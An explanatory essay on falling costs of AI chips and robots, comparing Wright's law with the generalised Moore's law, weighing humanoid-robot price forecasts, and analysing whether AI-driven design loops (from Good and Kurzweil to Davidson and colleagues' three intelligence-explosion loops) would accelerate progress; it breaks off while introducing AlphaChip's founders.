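# Falling costs of AI hardware and robots, and whether automated design keeps them falling

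## How costs fall with time and with output

Computing has been getting cheaper for more than sixty years, and for most of that time engineers have used computers to design the next computers. Robots and factory machines also contain computers and are designed on them. Will the costs of robots and factory machines fall in the same way? Will AI that designs chips and machines keep costs falling, or make them fall faster?

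The hope that automated design will keep costs falling is old. Gordon Moore, who then ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, speculated in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that "design automation procedures" might one day turn a logic diagram into a working circuit with no special engineering. Software of this kind is now called electronic design automation, and it turns a description of a circuit into a checked layout ready for manufacture. A design loop is a cycle in which people use a technology to design its own better or cheaper successor.

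A design loop can run for decades at very different speeds, so we cannot infer from its existence how fast costs will fall. To estimate that, forecasters mostly use two formulas, one relating cost to the total number of units an industry has made and the other relating cost to time.

### Cost and output

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the output formula in 1936. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of a wartime bomber factory, Wright plotted the cost of airplanes against their sequence number in production. On logarithmic scales the curves came out as straight lines. A straight line on such scales means a power law:

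c(x) = c(1) × x⁻ᵇ

Here x is cumulative production (every unit made so far, not just this year's), c(x) is the cost of unit number x, c(1) is the cost of the first unit, and b sets the steepness of the fall. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. Unit cost therefore falls by the same percentage with every doubling, and that percentage is the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ

Wright's law is the hypothesis that costs behave this way. A plot of a product's cost against its cumulative production is called an experience curve or learning curve. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) distinguishes the hypothesis from the plotted data, which is sensible because the points need not fall on a straight line.

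If a robot has a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. If the thousandth robot costs $100,000 to build, the two-thousandth costs $80,000, the four-thousandth $64,000 and the eight-thousandth $51,200. These three doublings cut the cost by about 49%. The next three will cut it by the same percentage, but they require total production to grow from 8,000 robots to 64,000.

| Learning rate | b | Doublings that halve unit cost | Required growth in cumulative production |
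|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 times |
| 29% | 0.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| 21% | 0.33 | 3 | 8 times |
| 16% | 0.25 | 4 | 16 times |
| 13% | 0.2 | 5 | 32 times |
| 7% | 0.1 | 10 | 1,024 times |

Small differences in the learning rate greatly change how much an industry must produce to halve its costs. Cumulative output has to grow about eightfold at a learning rate of 21%, but about 32-fold at 13%. The starting point matters too. A company that has built a thousand robots needs to build seven thousand more for three doublings, while an industry that has built a million machines needs to build seven million more.

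Older texts often give the percentage that remains after each doubling of output instead of the percentage saved. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) describes an 80% curve in aircraft assembly, where the eighth plane took 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. That is a learning rate of 20%. Wright's own version also used the average for all units made so far, not the figure for the latest unit. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives an example with a 90% curve. If the first ten units cost $100 each on average, the first twenty average $90 and the first forty $81. The newest unit always costs less than the running average (about two-thirds as much at a 20% learning rate, once production is well under way). Both fall by the same percentage per doubling, though, so the learning rate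 applies to either.

The early aircraft studies mostly counted labour. *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, by Henderson, reports that labour hours usually fell 10 to 15% per doubling of accumulated output. The Boston Consulting Group, which Henderson founded, extended the idea in 1966 to the whole cost of a product. Its evidence came from semiconductors, including one group whose prices, after inflation, fell about 25% each time the industry's accumulated output doubled. Henderson came to believe that the effect occurred in every business and every element of cost, but he admitted that nobody had adequately explained it.

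Wright attributed the fall in costs to workers becoming more proficient, fewer changes disrupting them, setup time being spread over more units, and better tooling letting less skilled people do the job. Mishina points out that Adam Smith had explained the productivity of a pin factory in almost the same terms, although Smith was writing about large-scale production, not accumulated experience. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. He was right to be careful, because a falling curve does not show whether past production caused the fall, and economists have had to test that separately.

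### Cost and time

Moore's 1965 article based its famous forecast of the number of components on a chip on an argument about cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But more complex circuits fail more often in manufacture, which pushes the cost per component back up. At any given time, therefore, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965. It had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the manufacturing cost per component down to a tenth of its 1965 level, and 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

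Moore's law in its original sense is this regular doubling of components. Forecasters also use the name for any cost that falls by a fixed percentage per year, whatever the product. In the notation of this generalised version, which Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied to 53 technologies, the cost in year t is

p(t) = p(0) × e⁻ᵐᵗ

where m is a constant yearly rate of decline. Moore's hoped-for tenfold fall in five years works out at 37% a year. Output appears nowhere in the formula. If it were literally true, costs would keep falling in an industry whose production stood still.

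The formula does not determine the size or sign of m. Farmer and Lafond compare three energy sources. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive. The inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no overall trend.

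Coal is a problem for Henderson's claim that the experience curve is universal, because the total amount ever mined has doubled many times without the steady fall in price that the curve predicts. McNerney and colleagues suggest that coal behaves like a traded commodity, and that speculation would soon destroy any easily predictable trend in its price. A power plant is more like a technology, and knowledge about how to build it can accumulate. They conclude that the cost of coal-fired electricity cannot fall below the fluctuating cost of the coal, however cheap the plants become. Material prices could similarly limit how cheap robots become, since robots contain steel, copper and magnets. Better design can reduce the amount of metal in a robot and the work needed to shape it, but it has little effect on the metal's market price.

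### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

Suppose an industry's cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that x(t) = x(0) × eᵍᵗ. Put this into Wright's law and the result is a cost proportional to e⁻ᵇᵍᵗ. That is the generalised Moore's law, with

yearly rate of fall = b × g

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that an industry whose output grows exponentially will appear to obey both Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law, whichever of them (if either) describes the real cause. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested this on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every one, and the relation Sahal derived between the two laws held closely. Wright's law gave only slightly better forecasts than the generalised Moore's law.

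Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the exercise with a different statistical method. Their estimates for three products appear below. The yearly rates are in natural logarithms, so a fall of 0.498 means that the cost drops by 39% in a year. The learning rates are calculated from b.

| Product | b | Learning rate | Growth rate g | b × g | Measured rate of fall |
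|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.849 | 44% | 0.582 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.680 | 38% | 0.634 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Solar modules | 0.380 | 23% | 0.318 | 0.121 | 0.121 |

The fall in transistor costs would be hard to match in other products, because transistors combined a very high learning rate with cumulative production that grew by almost 80% a year. A product with a learning rate of 20% would have to multiply its cumulative production nearly fivefold every year for its cost to fall as fast.

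Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law imply different costs when annual output stops growing. A factory that opened ten years ago and makes the same number of robots every year will double its cumulative production over the next ten years, again over the following twenty, and again over the forty after that. With a 20% learning rate, Wright's law implies that costs will fall by 20% over the next decade and by another 20% over the two decades after it. The generalised Moore's law implies that they will keep falling at the same yearly rate. Such cases are rare in the data, which makes it hard to tell which law is right, and Lafond and colleagues show that even an industry with erratic yearly output tends to have a smooth running total.

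A government or company can bring costs down sooner by building more now, but only if production causes the fall. If costs fall over time regardless of output, early buyers just pay more.

### Price, quality and research

Unit cost is what a maker spends to produce one item, and price is what the buyer pays. Researchers usually want to study costs, but firms seldom publish them, and Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that they often use prices instead. Related measures can fall by very different amounts. Mishina found that direct labour per airframe at Boeing's main B-17 bomber plant fell 89%, from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The price the US government paid fell only 40%, from $242,200 for the first plane of the mass-produced version to $144,824 for the last. Labour was only part of a bomber's cost, and the plane had also improved.

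Price and cost can also diverge for commercial reasons. *The Experience Curve—Reviewed* (Henderson, 1974) found that prices of crushed limestone and integrated circuits fell in parallel with costs. For gas ranges and the plastic PVC, prices barely moved for years while costs fell and the leading maker's margin widened. Then an aggressive newcomer, or a recession that left factories idle, would set off a long, steep fall in prices. A learning rate estimated from prices will therefore be too low if the data come from the flat years and too high if they come from the steep decline. A robot maker that sells below cost to win customers would distort the price record in the same way.

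A fair comparison of costs over time also needs quality adjustment, a correction for changes in what the product can do. McNerney and colleagues observe that the Model T Ford followed Wright's law well for as long as Ford made it, but that the company's next cars performed better and cost more. A plot of Ford's car prices without quality adjustment would wrongly suggest that progress had reversed. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake with robots. If a new model is half the price but can lift only half as much, the price per unit of lifting capacity has not fallen.

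For computing, analysts partly solve this problem by using price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. The usual unit is FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) applies the measure to graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and corrects for inflation. It uses theoretical peak speed, which real programs do not necessarily reach. The research group Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar for AI chips grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which means that the price of a given amount of computing fell about 33% a year, not 49%. Robots have no agreed equivalent of FLOP/s, so comparisons of their prices are rougher.

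All the learning rates above are per doubling of production. Economists who study innovation often use research effort instead. They define returns to research as the number of times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If returns are 3, twice the research yields eight times the performance. If they are one half, doubling performance takes four times the research.

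The relationship between cost and cumulative research is the same kind of power law as the one between cost and cumulative production. The two are easy to confuse because an industry that sells more can usually afford more research, so both totals rise together. The distinction matters a good deal for AI, because software that designs chips adds to research without necessarily increasing the number of chips produced. There is much more reason to expect large savings from such software if costs fall because of research than if they fall because factories gain experience.

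### From a chip design to a robot

Several industries help turn a chip design into a working machine. Designers at a company such as Nvidia describe a circuit in code, and electronic design automation software converts the code into a layout and checks it. The designers then send the finished design to a factory, a step called tape-out. The factory often belongs to a different company, such as TSMC in Taiwan, and builds up the circuit layer by layer on discs of silicon. For an AI processor, the manufacturer then mounts the chip beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which costs more than any other component of an AI chip. The factory buys its machines from specialised equipment makers such as ASML in the Netherlands, whose lithography machines project circuit patterns onto the silicon.

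AI that designs better circuits improves the first step in this chain. It can get more computing out of each square millimetre of silicon, but the prices of memory, factory time and lithography machines depend on later steps.

A robot has a frame, a power supply, sensors, a computer and a gripper or hand. Each joint is moved by a motor unit called an actuator, and most actuators contain a reducer, a gearbox that lowers speed to increase turning force. A typical industrial arm has six joints and a humanoid robot has two dozen or more, so each robot's cost includes many actuators. Cheaper chips can directly lower the cost of the computer and some of the sensors. If chips made up a tenth of a robot's cost (an illustrative number), free chips would make the robot 10% cheaper. The motors, gears and bearings, and the machine tools used to make them, would cost the same as before.

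Factory equipment may itself become cheaper, and its cost contributes to the cost of every robot. If robots could do most of the work of making robots and factory equipment, their output might in turn increase production. The robot doubling time measures how quickly this could happen. It is the time in which a stock of robots and the equipment used to make them could produce an equal stock of both.

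### Three views of what comes next

One view is that robots will get cheaper as companies make more of them, as solar modules did, whether or not AI helps design them. Another is that AI will make costs fall faster, because it can supply far more research effort than human engineers can, and robots can eventually supply the labour to build what it designs. A third view, contrary to both, is that computing is an exception, because smaller transistors were faster, used less power and cost less to make, while shrinking a gearbox doesn't bring all these gains at once. The people who hold these views disagree about whether increased production causes costs to fall or merely happens at the same time, and about how much research each improvement in computing required. They also disagree about how much of the progress in chips came from automated design, and whether robots and factory equipment have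 become cheaper at all after adjusting for quality. Finally, they have very different expectations of how much robots and design software can speed up physical production, which still requires mining metal, building factories and testing machines.

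## The view that robots will get cheaper as more are made

Several forecasters apply Wright's law to humanoid robots and conclude that they will soon be cheap. RethinkX, a think tank that studies how new technologies displace old ones, compares the robots with solar panels and batteries, which became much cheaper as factories made more of them. In RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026), research director Adam Dorr predicts that robots will cost far less than $10,000 once other robots build them all.

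### Who makes the forecasts

Most of these forecasters have a commercial interest in robots or in selling forecasts, and outsiders can check little of their data. RethinkX is a non-profit that gets its core funding from its founders, James Arbib and Tony Seba, and from a foundation Arbib set up. A sister organisation offers advice based on its research. Readers can enter their own assumptions about a robot's cost, lifespan and productivity in RethinkX's *Robotics ROI Calculator*, but RethinkX describes its forecast of how fast costs will fall as a "rough estimate".

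ARK Invest is an investment adviser that specialises in what it calls disruptive innovation. *Robotics* (TK, 2026) puts the potential market for general-purpose robots at about $26 trillion, using charts that may rest partly on ARK's internal analyses. *Humanoid Robot* (Du and Isayama, 2024), by analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, discloses that the bank does business, or seeks to, with companies that its research covers. IDTechEx, a market research firm, interviews companies along the supply chain. Its report *Humanoid Robots 2026-2036* starts at $7,500 a copy, and only paying customers can see the component costs and yearly cost forecasts.

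Some robot makers, which have a clear commercial interest, predict that robots will get cheaper. The Chinese company Leju thought its costs could fall from 600,000 yuan per robot to 150,000 by the end of 2025, according to Drives & Controls' *Mercedes and BMW explore using humanoid robots*. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing the Optimus humanoid, has suggested that a humanoid will eventually cost less than half as much as a car.

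### From solar panels to humanoids

The argument starts from the many manufactured goods that have already followed learning curves. Lafond and colleagues estimate a learning rate of about 23% for solar modules. In *Re-examining Rates of Lithium-Ion Battery Technology Improvement and Cost Decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2021) found that the price of lithium-ion battery cells per unit of energy stored fell about 20% with each doubling of the cumulative market.

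Learning rates vary more in other industries. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) uses data from Nagy and colleagues to calculate how many doublings of output it takes to halve costs. It gives 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware (equivalent to a learning rate of 24 to 50%), 2 to 5 for a mixed group of mostly electrical products (13 to 29%), and as many as 10 for some chemical and energy products (as little as 7%). If the cost of humanoids falls like that of other electrical products, a 20% learning rate is a reasonable guess.

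Cumulative output of humanoids is also small enough that it could soon double many times. Companies have sold about seven million industrial robot arms since the 1960s, according to ARK Invest's *Robotics*, but only tens of thousands of humanoids and four-legged robots. At about 500,000 arms a year, the arm industry needs 14 years to double its cumulative output. An industry that has made 30,000 humanoids needs to make only 30,000 more to double its output, and the home-robot company 1X took orders for 10,000 in five days.

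A new robot doesn't have to start with expensive parts, because makers of cars, phones and drones already buy many of the same parts in huge numbers. Seba, Dorr and Libby argue in *Near-zero cost labor* that humanoids have become possible because batteries, sensors, cameras, chips, motors and actuators have all improved together. Most of the hardware is ready for commercial use, according to Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024).

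But parts shared with other products lower a robot's cost in a different way from early doublings, and it is easy to count the benefit twice. A battery cell is cheap because factories have already made billions of them, so another million humanoids will hardly add to the total. Only the parts peculiar to robots, and the work of assembling them, are early enough in production for total output to double quickly. Actuators and joints make up more than half the cost of building a humanoid, according to the investment bank William Blair. If half of a robot's cost falls 20% with each doubling and the other half stays the same, the robot still costs 55% as much after ten doublings, against 11% if the whole cost fell at that rate. The shared parts may get cheaper too, but that will depend mainly on how many cars and phones people buy.

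Material costs could also slow the fall in prices. The Boston Consulting Group expected them to make industrial robot prices level off at roughly $24,000 in 2025. Writing for ARK, Korus (2017) replied in *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* that 3D printing could cut the material in a robot by up to 75% with no loss of performance, and he forecast a price below $11,000.

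Cheaper robots should find more uses, and the extra sales should bring the next doubling sooner. Korus relied on this feedback when he forecast sales of 3.4 million industrial robots in 2025, up from about 380,000 in 2017. But the consulting firm Deloitte puts annual sales at roughly 500,000 since 2021. The International Federation of Robotics values the market for new installations at $16.5 billion, which at that volume comes to very roughly $33,000 per robot, three times the price Korus forecast.

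ARK argues that sales of industrial arms have been limited because an arm repeats a fixed routine in a workplace arranged around it, so a lower price opens up only so many jobs. A humanoid that could work in ordinary homes and factories, it argues, would have a much larger market. This is plausible, but if it is right, the feedback depends on better software as well as cheaper hardware, and we cannot use the sales history of industrial arms to predict how strong the feedback will be.

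### The cost of an hour's work

Seba and colleagues at RethinkX argue that a robot's purchase price matters less than the cost of an hour of its labour, because employers will compare the hourly cost with wages. They calculate it by dividing the robot's total lifetime cost by the useful hours it works. They assume 7,000 hours a year for three years, or roughly 20,000 hours. A lifetime cost of $40,000 then gives $2 an hour, and $200,000 gives $10.

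RethinkX's later example is a $10,000 robot that works 22 hours a day for five years. That is about 40,000 hours, at 25 cents an hour before electricity and maintenance. The hourly cost is an eighth of the $40,000 robot's, because this robot costs a quarter as much and works twice as many hours over its life. This is a strength of the argument, since makers can lower the cost of robot labour by improving reliability even if unit costs stop falling.

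RethinkX's *15 Insights into Humanoid Robotics* forecasts that humanoid robots will cost less than $10 an hour when they enter the market, less than $1 before 2035 and less than 10 cents before 2045. Seba and colleagues expect costs to improve at least tenfold every eight years, a fall of about 25% a year. RethinkX justifies this by appealing to experience curves, but a forecast based on time is a generalised Moore's law, not Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production.

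Ten cents an hour is a very demanding target. Over 40,000 hours, it allows $4,000 for the robot, its repairs and its power. If the robot drew half a kilowatt and electricity cost 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost $2,000, half of the total.

An hour of robot labour may also achieve less than an hour of human labour. If a robot costs $2 an hour but works at a quarter of a person's speed, replacing an hour of human work costs $8. RethinkX recognises this and recommends measuring tasks per hour per dollar, but its headline forecasts are in dollars per hour. IDTechEx is more cautious and expects operating costs below $5 an hour by around 2030 for busy robots, according to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. For 2026, IDTechEx estimates that a busy robot could pay for itself in about six months and a moderately busy one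 in about 15.

### How much depends on the learning rate

Suppose, for illustration, that the industry has made 30,000 humanoids and the latest one cost $50,000 to build. Ten doublings would raise cumulative output about a thousandfold, to about 30 million robots. The table shows what a robot would then cost at different learning rates.

| Learning rate | Share of the original cost left | Unit cost |
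|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | $29,900 |
| 10% | 35% | $17,400 |
| 20% | 11% | $5,400 |
| 23% (solar modules) | 7% | $3,700 |
| 50% (ARK's figure for industrial robots) | 0.1% | $49 |

Output grows by the same amount in every row, so the differences come entirely from the assumed learning rate. At 20%, Dorr's robot for less than $10,000 looks easy to achieve. At 15%, ten doublings are just enough to get below $10,000, and at 10% it would take about 15 doublings.

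ARK's 50% is far above the usual range, and higher than even the 44% that Lafond and colleagues estimated for transistors. Korus based it on past production and prices. According to ARK figures reported by the accounting firm EY, the average price of an industrial robot fell from $47,000 in 2011 to about $23,000 in 2022. Korus also found that robot companies' gross margins stayed fairly stable while prices halved, which suggests that costs fell too. But stable margins don't rule out the possibility that buyers had switched to smaller or simpler robots. Davidson and Hadshar include ARK's rate in their comparison, but note that ARK provides no raw data and that nobody has a trustworthy experience curve for robots.

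*Big Ideas 2026*, a Metatrends newsletter article about ARK's research, was still repeating the figure in 2026. Yet ARK doesn't seem to expect humanoid prices to follow it for long. Krasnova, writing for the investment site Oninvest, reports that ARK expects the price of robots like Optimus to fall to between $20,000 and $25,000.

Other forecasts imply much lower learning rates. IDTechEx expects the average selling price of a humanoid to fall from about $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 by 2030. The implied learning rate is 16% if cumulative output grows a hundredfold, and 11% if it grows a thousandfold. Francis (2025) reports in *Humanoid robots forecast to see '14-fold market expansion in five years'* that Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD planned to expand the use of humanoids in their factories more than tenfold between 2025 and 2026 while cutting the cost of each by over 25%. If deployment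 is used as a stand-in for cumulative output, the learning rate is only about 8% per doubling. Prices could therefore fall as far as forecast without an exceptional learning rate, provided that production grows enormously.

Forecasters who agree about the learning rate could still disagree by decades about when robots will become cheap, if they expect production to grow at different speeds. Goldman Sachs forecasts shipments of 1.4 million humanoids a year by 2035, and at that pace it would take more than 20 years to make 30 million. Seba, Dorr and Libby, in *This time, we are the horses*, think the world could make humanoids at least as fast as cars, roughly 100 million a year, and eventually as fast as smartphones. At the rate of car production, 30 million would take less than four months.

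### Cheaper robots or simpler ones

The recent fall in costs looks much faster than any of these learning rates would suggest. Du and Isayama estimate that the cost of making a humanoid fell about 40% in a year, from a range of $50,000 to $250,000 to a range of $30,000 to $150,000, when they had expected a fall of 15 to 20%. RethinkX dates this fall to 2025, but the estimate is from January 2024 and describes the year before.

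Critics can object that such falls come partly from simpler products. Du and Isayama attribute the savings mainly to cheaper components and a wider choice of suppliers, after a period in which laboratories had used the best-performing parts available. Using less capable parts makes a robot cheaper, but that saving has little to do with experience. An average price can also fall when a company like Unitree adds a small, basic model to its range. But some of the improvement was more like what Wright described. One type of screw became much cheaper when manufacturers switched from shaping it with electric sparks to cutting it mechanically.

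Seba and colleagues reply that new technologies often start out worse than what they replace. They call this "disruption from below" and give the example of digital cameras, which established companies mocked for performing poorly while ignoring how quickly they were improving. A slow, clumsy humanoid can still be worth buying if it is cheap enough for simple jobs. Korus (2024), in *How ARK Is Thinking About Humanoid Robotics*, calculates that a $16,000 humanoid would need to raise productivity by little more than 5% to be worth its cost. Sales of basic robots would pay for better ones and add to the industry's experience.

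That is a good answer to anyone who thinks basic robots won't sell, but a learning rate calculated from their prices still needs to be adjusted for quality. Suppose the average price falls 40% while cumulative output doubles, but a robot of unchanged ability becomes only 15% cheaper. Projecting the 40% fall over ten doublings gives a price that is 0.6% of today's, when a robot of unchanged ability would still cost 20% of what it does now.

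## The view that machines designing machines will speed up the fall

Forecasts based on Wright's law depend on factories making far more robots. Some forecasters think costs could fall much faster, because AI will do a growing share of the research that makes machines better and cheaper. Those machines can then run more AI, which does more research.

### From Good to Kurzweil

The mathematician I. J. Good gave this idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and these could do the same. He called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument gives a reason to expect machines to keep designing better machines, but no way to estimate how fast, since each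 new design might be harder to find than the last.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the computer industry was already speeding up. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes how computer workstations replaced designers' drafting boards in the 1980s and software took over more and more design steps. The time to bring a new generation of computers to market fell from two years to less than nine months. Computer capacity had doubled every two years since the Second World War, but the doubling time shrank to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. Moravec thought it might shrink further.

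We can't attribute all of this to automated design. Microcomputers reached ordinary consumers in the same decade, and the extra sales and competition could also have contributed. The doubling time also didn't keep shrinking. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the FLOP/s per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years.

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, based his forecast of falling robot prices on growing production rather than on design. He expected general-purpose robots to sell first to factories, become cheaper as makers produced more, and eventually cost less than a small car. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, a later essay on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website, argues that a steady engineering effort could produce exponentially more complex robots, especially if engineers leave more of the search for designs to increasingly powerful machines.

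Kurzweil himself wrote the loop down as equations. His example, in a piece for Edge, was that computer designers set some high-level parameters and computers then work out twelve levels of intermediate design. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, assumes that computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

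V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the generalised Moore's law, in which knowledge and computing power both grow at a constant percentage rate. So in Kurzweil's model, a design loop keeps costs falling but doesn't make them fall faster. He gets acceleration only by also assuming that spending on computing grows exponentially, which makes knowledge grow at a rising percentage rate.

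The result depends heavily on the assumption that twice the knowledge gives twice the computing power. Kurzweil thought this was conservative, because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. If he is right, the loop would accelerate even with constant spending.

### Three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the process into three loops, each with its own delays. The paper is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

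In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other software behind AI. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model, although developers can fine-tune an existing model much sooner. Better software gets more out of each chip but doesn't make the chip cheaper. The software loop matters for hardware costs mainly because it could supply many AI systems capable of designing hardware.

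In the chip technology loop, AI does all the thinking that researchers now do at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The same number of factories then produces better chips, which run more and better AI researchers. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but a few new chips add little to the world's computing power. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many new chips as already exist would take about a year. Improvements to lithography take longer, because ASML has to build new machines and chip makers have to install them.

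The chip production loop increases the number of chips instead of their quality. Robots mine the materials, then build and run the factories. The extra chips run more AI, which designs better robots. The main delay is building a chip factory, which takes years.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. AI companies can record how their own staff write software and use the records as training data. Chip research, as Davidson and colleagues define it, is also mostly thinking, but much of the knowledge is held at other companies, where experienced researchers pass it on to apprentices. Its tasks are more varied, and researchers often need a physical experiment to test an idea. Chip production involves physical work of every kind, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

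They expect each loop to keep running when the next one starts. In their gradual scenario, software and chip research aren't enough to accelerate progress, so AI keeps improving at roughly its 2020–2024 pace until robots can expand chip production. In their rapid scenario, a burst of software progress produces AI that can shorten the delays in chip research and factory building. Cheap hardware would arrive much sooner in the rapid scenario, even if the returns to chip research were the same in both.

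### When a loop speeds up

A design loop accelerates only if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain this condition in words in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*

Let R be cumulative research, so that 200 people working for a year add twice as much as 100 people. Let A be the performance of the technology and r the returns to research:

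A = k × Rʳ

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling performance doubles the amount of research AI does in a year:

dR/dt = s × A = s × k × Rʳ

Dividing by R gives the percentage rate at which research grows:

growth rate = s × k × Rʳ⁻¹

If r is 1, R drops out of the equation and the growth rate is constant. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as research accumulates, and if r is below 1, it falls. This is because each doubling of cumulative research needs twice as much new work as the one before. If performance has also doubled, AI can do that work in the same time, and if performance has more than doubled, AI can do it faster.

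The table shows a simple run in which the first doubling of research takes two years.

| Doubling of cumulative research | Returns of 0.5 | Returns of 1 | Returns of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second | 2.8 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Third | 4 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| Fourth | 5.7 years | 2 years | 3 months |
| Fifth | 8 years | 2 years | 6 weeks |
| Total time | 22.5 years | 10 years | 3.9 years |
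| Total gain in performance | 5.7 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |

With returns of 0.5, performance improves by the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage gains shrink. With returns of 1, we get Kurzweil's steady exponential. With returns of 2, performance would double an infinite number of times within four years. No real industry could do that, because returns would fall as the technology approached physical limits and because making things takes time.

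Progress can also speed up suddenly without accelerating afterwards. If AI suddenly did ten times as much chip research as human engineers do now, the price of computing would fall faster for a while even if returns were 0.5.

High returns to research don't make progress accelerate while humans do the research, because better chips don't increase the number of engineers. If cumulative research grows at a steady percentage rate, performance grows at r times that rate, where r is the returns to research. With an r of 5 and cumulative research growing 7% a year, performance would grow about 35% a year for as long as both numbers held.

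Davidson and colleagues use world population as a historical example of acceleration. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it. But population growth has since slowed sharply, mainly because people chose to have fewer children. High returns are therefore not enough to keep a feedback loop going, because people also have to keep reinvesting its output.

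### How strong the loops might be

For chips, Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of FLOP/s per dollar. At that rate, doubling the research cuts the price of computing by about 97%.

They then adjust the estimated returns to hardware research for a world where AI does the thinking. This research also needs laboratories, equipment and test chips, so they assume that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, which lowers the estimate from 5 to 3. Better chips can run more AI researchers and also train more capable ones, so they double the estimate to 6. They then cut it to about 4 because the easier discoveries come first. They also allow for a further cut because some experts believe current chip technology is near its limits, but the estimate stays well above 1.

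Much depends on the 60%, which is an assumption. Using it means assuming that extra thinking helps even if the number of experiments stays the same. If chip researchers spend much of their time waiting for test results, a million AI researchers might soon spend most of their time waiting too. Davidson and colleagues accept that such a bottleneck would weaken all three loops at once. These doubts are presumably why they put the chance that the chip technology loop accelerates by itself at only 65%, even though their central estimate of the returns is about 4.

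| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | About 100,000-fold |

The argument is simplest for chip production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives returns of 1. Improvements in robot technology raise returns above 1, while scarcer raw materials lower them. Davidson and colleagues expect innovation to more than make up for scarcity, as it has in the past.

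The loops also help each other, and in the researchers' model the loops' returns add up. A software loop with returns of 0.6 and a chip technology loop with returns of 0.7 would each slow down alone but accelerate together. The researchers put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined and about 90% for all three loops. These estimates, which they call very rough, leave out regulation, conflict and anything else people might do to slow AI down.

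The last column of the table measures effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. For chip technology, the millionfold gain would take energy efficiency up to Landauer's limit, a physical minimum on the energy that ordinary computing needs. The estimated room for improvement within the current type of chip technology is only about a hundredfold, or fewer than seven doublings. If each doubling of cumulative research still brought five doublings of performance, the industry would use up that room by the time its cumulative research reached two and a half times today's level. The chip technology loop could therefore be strong but brief unless researchers find a successor to today's chips.

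Landauer's limit restricts energy use, not price, so a chip that can't become any more efficient could still become cheaper to make, for example if factories and their equipment cost less. The room for chip production to grow 100,000-fold comes from using more of the energy available on Earth. Capturing all the energy the sun gives off would add an estimated further billionfold.

### Why shorter design cycles matter

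Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini want to shorten the delays in the chip technology loop. They created AlphaChip, Google's AI system for arranging the components of a chip, and then founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate the rest of chip design. They explain their reasoning in *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a podcast interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

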